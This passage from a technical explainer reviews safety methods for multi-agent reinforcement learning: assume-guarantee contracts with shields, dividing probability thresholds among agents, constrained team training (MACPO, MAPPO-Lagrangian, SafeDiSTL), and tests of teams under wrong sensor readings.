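Repeating step 4 would not change the remaining list. The contract passes if its promises imply the safety rule and the starting combination is still on the list. The computer then picks suitable masks for each remaining combination, preferring those that leave the agents the most actions, and gives each agent its own mask.

Adalat and colleagues prove that agents who stay within their masks never break the safety rule. The run starts in a combination on the list, and every joint action the masks allow leads to another combination on the list, so no monitor enters a bad state. Every agent therefore keeps its promise, and together the promises imply the rule. The drivers' conditional promises would fail this test, because they don't imply that both stay in lane. Two unconditional promises to stay in lane would pass, provided each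 driver can always keep theirs.

The theorem also requires that each agent can work out its own mask from the contract and what it has observed. If an agent can't do this, the agents need to communicate during the run. An agent doesn't have to know its teammates' masks.

In the repeated crossing game, the ego agent could promise to wait in even rounds and the other driver to wait in odd rounds. In each round, one driver's mask contains both actions and the other's contains only Wait. Each driver can then go in half the rounds without any risk of a collision, as with the traffic light. Instead of a light, the drivers need to agree on which round it is.

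### Choosing a contract and testing it

Many contracts may pass, and a strict one can be better than the one that allows the most actions, because it can make it easier for the agents to learn to coordinate. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of contracts before training. During training, the team uses one contract for a block of five or ten runs and then picks the next, favouring those with high recent rewards and usually also those it has seldom tried. It switches only between runs, so that a single proof covers each whole run.

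If some contract in the library allows the best safe policy, the team can earn as much as under any safe arrangement, but Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the team will find that contract.

The experiments compared 15 learning methods on six simulated tasks, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The table shows how many contracts passed the check and whether any local shields enforced the same rule without promises.

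| Task | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Contracts passed | Local shields without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | Nobody tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
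| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots make way for requested deliveries | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back through the doors | 2 | 1 | No |

Pressure Plate shows why promises can be essential. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield must allow for an agent stepping off its plate, so it can never let the runner through a door. In the contract that passed, the two agents on the plates promise to stay there until the goal is reached, so the runner can cross.

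In the warehouse, an empty robot and a loaded robot sometimes have to make compatible moves in the same step. In those steps, no move by the empty robot is safe against everything the loaded one might do, so a shield without promises about the loaded robot's moves can have no actions to allow.

On the three tasks where local shields worked without promises, contracts raised the team's reward closer to that of a shielded team under central control. Choosing among contracts added almost no training time, not counting the time spent building the library. All six tasks had only two or three controlled agents, so the results don't show how well the search for contracts would work with a large team.

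### Dividing the threshold among promises

These guarantees are absolute, so the check in step 4 treats a one-in-a-million outcome like a certain one. At the crossing, no contract can let both drivers go at once, although a threshold of 0.05 would allow this a quarter of the time. If a driver who goes might slide into a car that waits, a contract can only make both drivers wait forever. If waiting is risky too, no contract passes the check. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

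The simplest way to add a threshold is to divide it among the promises. Suppose agent i breaks its promise with probability at most δᵢ, and danger is impossible while every agent keeps its promise. Then, by the union bound, the probability of danger is at most the sum of the δᵢ. With five agents and a threshold of 0.05, each agent could have a limit of 0.01. A designer can also give a larger share to an agent whose promise is harder to keep.

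Adding up the probabilities overestimates the risk only slightly. If the five agents fail independently, the probability that at least one breaks its promise is 0.049, compared with a sum of 0.05. Counting every broken promise as a crash overestimates the risk much more. Suppose both drivers at the crossing promise to wait. Under the union bound, each may break this promise 2.5% of the time, which gives a true danger probability of 0.000125. Under the exact limit, each could go half the time, because a crash requires both to go and happens only one time in five when they do.

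A designer can recover some of this by multiplying each δᵢ by the highest probability of danger once agent i has broken its promise. At the crossing, that probability is 0.2, so each driver may go 12.5% of the time. This is still far below half, because the calculation assumes that whenever one driver goes, the other does too.

Probabilistic assume-guarantee verification is more exact. The other driver promises that a property holds with at least a given probability. The verifier then computes the highest probability that the ego agent enters a danger state, across all behaviour the promise permits. If the model is known and the ego agent's policy is fixed, this computation is a linear programme.

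For example, suppose the other driver promises that, with probability at least 0.9, it will wait at all ten junctions. The union bound then gives a danger probability of at most 0.1, which is too weak to guarantee a threshold of 0.05. But the worst the driver can do within this promise is to go at every junction with probability 0.1 and at none otherwise. In that case, an ego agent that goes a third of the time has a danger probability just under 0.05. Without the promise, it could go only 2.6% of the time and still be sure of meeting the threshold.

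The other driver's promise has to hold whatever the ego agent does, so this form of the method needs the agents to have a fixed order, like the line of cars. When agents rely on one another, a designer can still use the step-by-step argument behind contracts, but the guaranteed probability falls with each step. If all the promises hold at each of ten steps with probability at least 0.995, given that they have held so far, they hold through all ten with probability at least 0.951.

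*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) already uses probabilistic contracts, although its contracts concern completing a task. Each contract covers one subtask and specifies a time limit and a required probability of success. The method assigns subtasks to agents, trains them, measures how often they succeed, and then adjusts the assignments and required probabilities until the team should meet its overall target. If an agent succeeds easily at its subtask, the method can raise that agent's required probability so that the others' can be lower. The teams succeeded in every final test run on three benchmarks.

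To use this method for safety, a designer would have to separate harmless failures from dangerous ones, because a team that succeeds in 95% of runs might either run out of time or crash in the other 5%. The method also assumes that agents not involved in a subtask can idle without getting in the way. The chess pieces in Klukas and Neary's main example can do this because they can share a square, but cars at a junction can't.

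### Training a team under a cost budget

A designer who controls all the agents can also train them together, without writing any promises. Each agent then learns to act alongside its eventual teammates. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) introduced two standard methods, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both limit the expected cost rather than the probability of entering a danger state.

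In MACPO, the agents update their policies one after another. Each agent looks for the change that most improves the team's reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit, given the changes earlier agents have just made. Each change must be small because the agent's estimates are accurate only near its current policy. If no small change keeps the cost within the limit, the agent reduces the cost instead. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and raises the penalty when the cost exceeds the limit.

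In theory, each round of MACPO increases the reward and respects the budget. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) explains that this doesn't carry over to individual runs of a trained neural network, because in practice MACPO relies on samples and approximations.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) replaces the budget with a constraint that must hold in every state the team visits. A car that is not yet in danger may already be going too fast to stop, so the team has to stay in a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which it can remain safe forever.

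Each agent learns a safety policy and a task policy. The safety policy is meant to keep the team out of danger, regardless of reward. The states from which the agents' safety policies succeed form the invariant set. Inside this set, each agent follows its task policy, which earns reward using only actions that keep the team in the set. Outside it, the agent follows its safety policy.

The agents again update one at a time, so ten agents with five actions each compare 50 options per state instead of almost ten million. However, they may settle on a smaller set than necessary. Suppose two robots carry a load that stays up only if both lift. If neither is lifting, neither can save the load by changing only its own action, so the method can stop there even though lifting together would save it. Li and Azizan prove that the task policies reach a generalised Nash equilibrium within the set.

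Li and Azizan's constraint is also absolute. When chance affects the next state, the team must stay safe with probability 1. The neural-network version of their method loses the strict guarantees. They tested it on three simulated walking robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. It earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations. MACPO failed to learn a policy without violations even on the simplest robot. Li and Azizan plot the size of the violations but don't report the share of runs that contained one.

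### Which teammate should change?

When a team breaks a shared limit, the penalty alone doesn't show which agent should act differently. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots pushing a load that hits an obstacle. To get around it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing.

The SafeDiSTL method penalizes the team whenever a run reaches a new worst violation, so the total penalty for a run equals its worst violation. A differentiable simulator then calculates how strongly each robot's action at that moment affected the safety margin over the whole run, and SafeDiSTL divides the penalty in proportion to these effects. For example, if one of three robots had twice as much effect as each of the others, it receives half the penalty and the others receive a quarter each.

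The method considers only the size of an effect, not its direction, so a robot that was pushing the load away from the obstacle can receive a large share. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this. The budget also limits the average depth of violations, not how often they happen, so a team that breaks the limit by a millimetre in every run could stay within budget.

The table shows how often trained teams broke the shared limit in test runs, averaged over six training runs.

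| Task | No constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a load past one obstacle | 89.6% | 90.9% | 66.6% | 18.0% |
| Two obstacles | 95.5% | 92.0% | 77.2% | 44.6% |
| Three obstacles | 97.4% | 92.5% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| Moving as a group while staying in radio contact | 99.1% | 68.8% | 43.4% | 45.3% |

Both limits include a margin, so not all of these violations are accidents. A load counts as too close at 2 centimetres, and a group breaks its limit slightly before it loses contact. Still, none of these teams would come close to meeting a threshold of 0.05 on the probability of a violation.

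Dividing the charge mainly helped the robots finish the task. With one obstacle, teams whose robots shared charges equally broke the limit in 25.6% of runs and reached the goal in 0.5%, while SafeDiSTL reached it in 42.2%. With three obstacles, the equal-share teams broke the limit in 37.8% of runs and never reached the goal. SafeDiSTL reached the goal in 13.1% of runs but broke the limit more than twice as often, so a low violation rate may mean that a team is no longer attempting the task.

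### When a teammate's sensors are wrong

Agents that have trained together rely on their teammates to behave as they did in training. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested what happens when some agents receive slightly wrong sensor readings. The experiments used teams of six agents trained with four methods to control a simulated robot hand. The table shows the total safety cost per run when three of the six agents had wrong readings. "Harmful errors" are errors chosen to raise the cost, and the figures are the highest costs among errors that didn't lower the reward.

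| Training method | Cost with correct readings | Cost with random errors | Cost with harmful errors | Change in reward with harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | +2% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | +1% |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | +0.3% |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 | +8% |

The team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian had no safety cost when its readings were correct or had random errors, so a test with random noise would not have revealed its weakness. Monitoring the reward would not have revealed it either, since the reward rose slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest also monitoring safety costs and comparing them with the predictions of the team's own model.

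They also prove an upper limit on the added cost per step, which grows with the size of the errors and with the square of the number of agents affected. The measured costs didn't always grow that fast. For MACPO, the harmful errors added about 40 to the cost with one agent affected, 60 with two and 64 with three.

Misreadings can also make a contract fail, because the soundness theorem assumes that each agent applies the right mask. If a driver at the crossing mistakes red for green one time in ten, while the driver with the green light always goes, the danger probability rises from 0 to 0.02.

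### An outsider who promised nothing

A contract binds only the agents that agree to it. A designer can still include outsiders in the model as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car. The front car is under no contract, so the shield of the car behind it must allow for any acceleration the front car might choose. The contracts let each car's shield ignore the car behind it, while every car remains protected against the front car. The proof covers only outsiders in the model, so it doesn't cover a car that cuts into the line unless the model includes one.

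At the crossing, promises from other drivers don't protect the ego agent from an outsider. If it can't tell outsiders from drivers who have promised to go at most half the time, it has to go less often as the share of outsiders grows. The limit on its probability of going falls from 0.5 to about 0.45 if a tenth of drivers are outsiders who always go, and to 0.33 if half are. At a traffic light, an ego agent that goes on every green faces a danger probability of 0.2 times the share of outsiders whenever its light is green. It therefore stays within the threshold as long as no more than a quarter of drivers ignore red. These figures assume the ego agent meets drivers at random. An outsider who seeks it out at the crossing brings the limit back to 0.25.

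Joint training offers a weaker guarantee because the cost budget applies to runs with the agents' own teammates, not with strangers. The self-trained driving policies of Distelzweig and colleagues did much worse in unfamiliar traffic. A designer could add strangers to the training runs, but the budget would then cover only the mixture of strangers in those runs.
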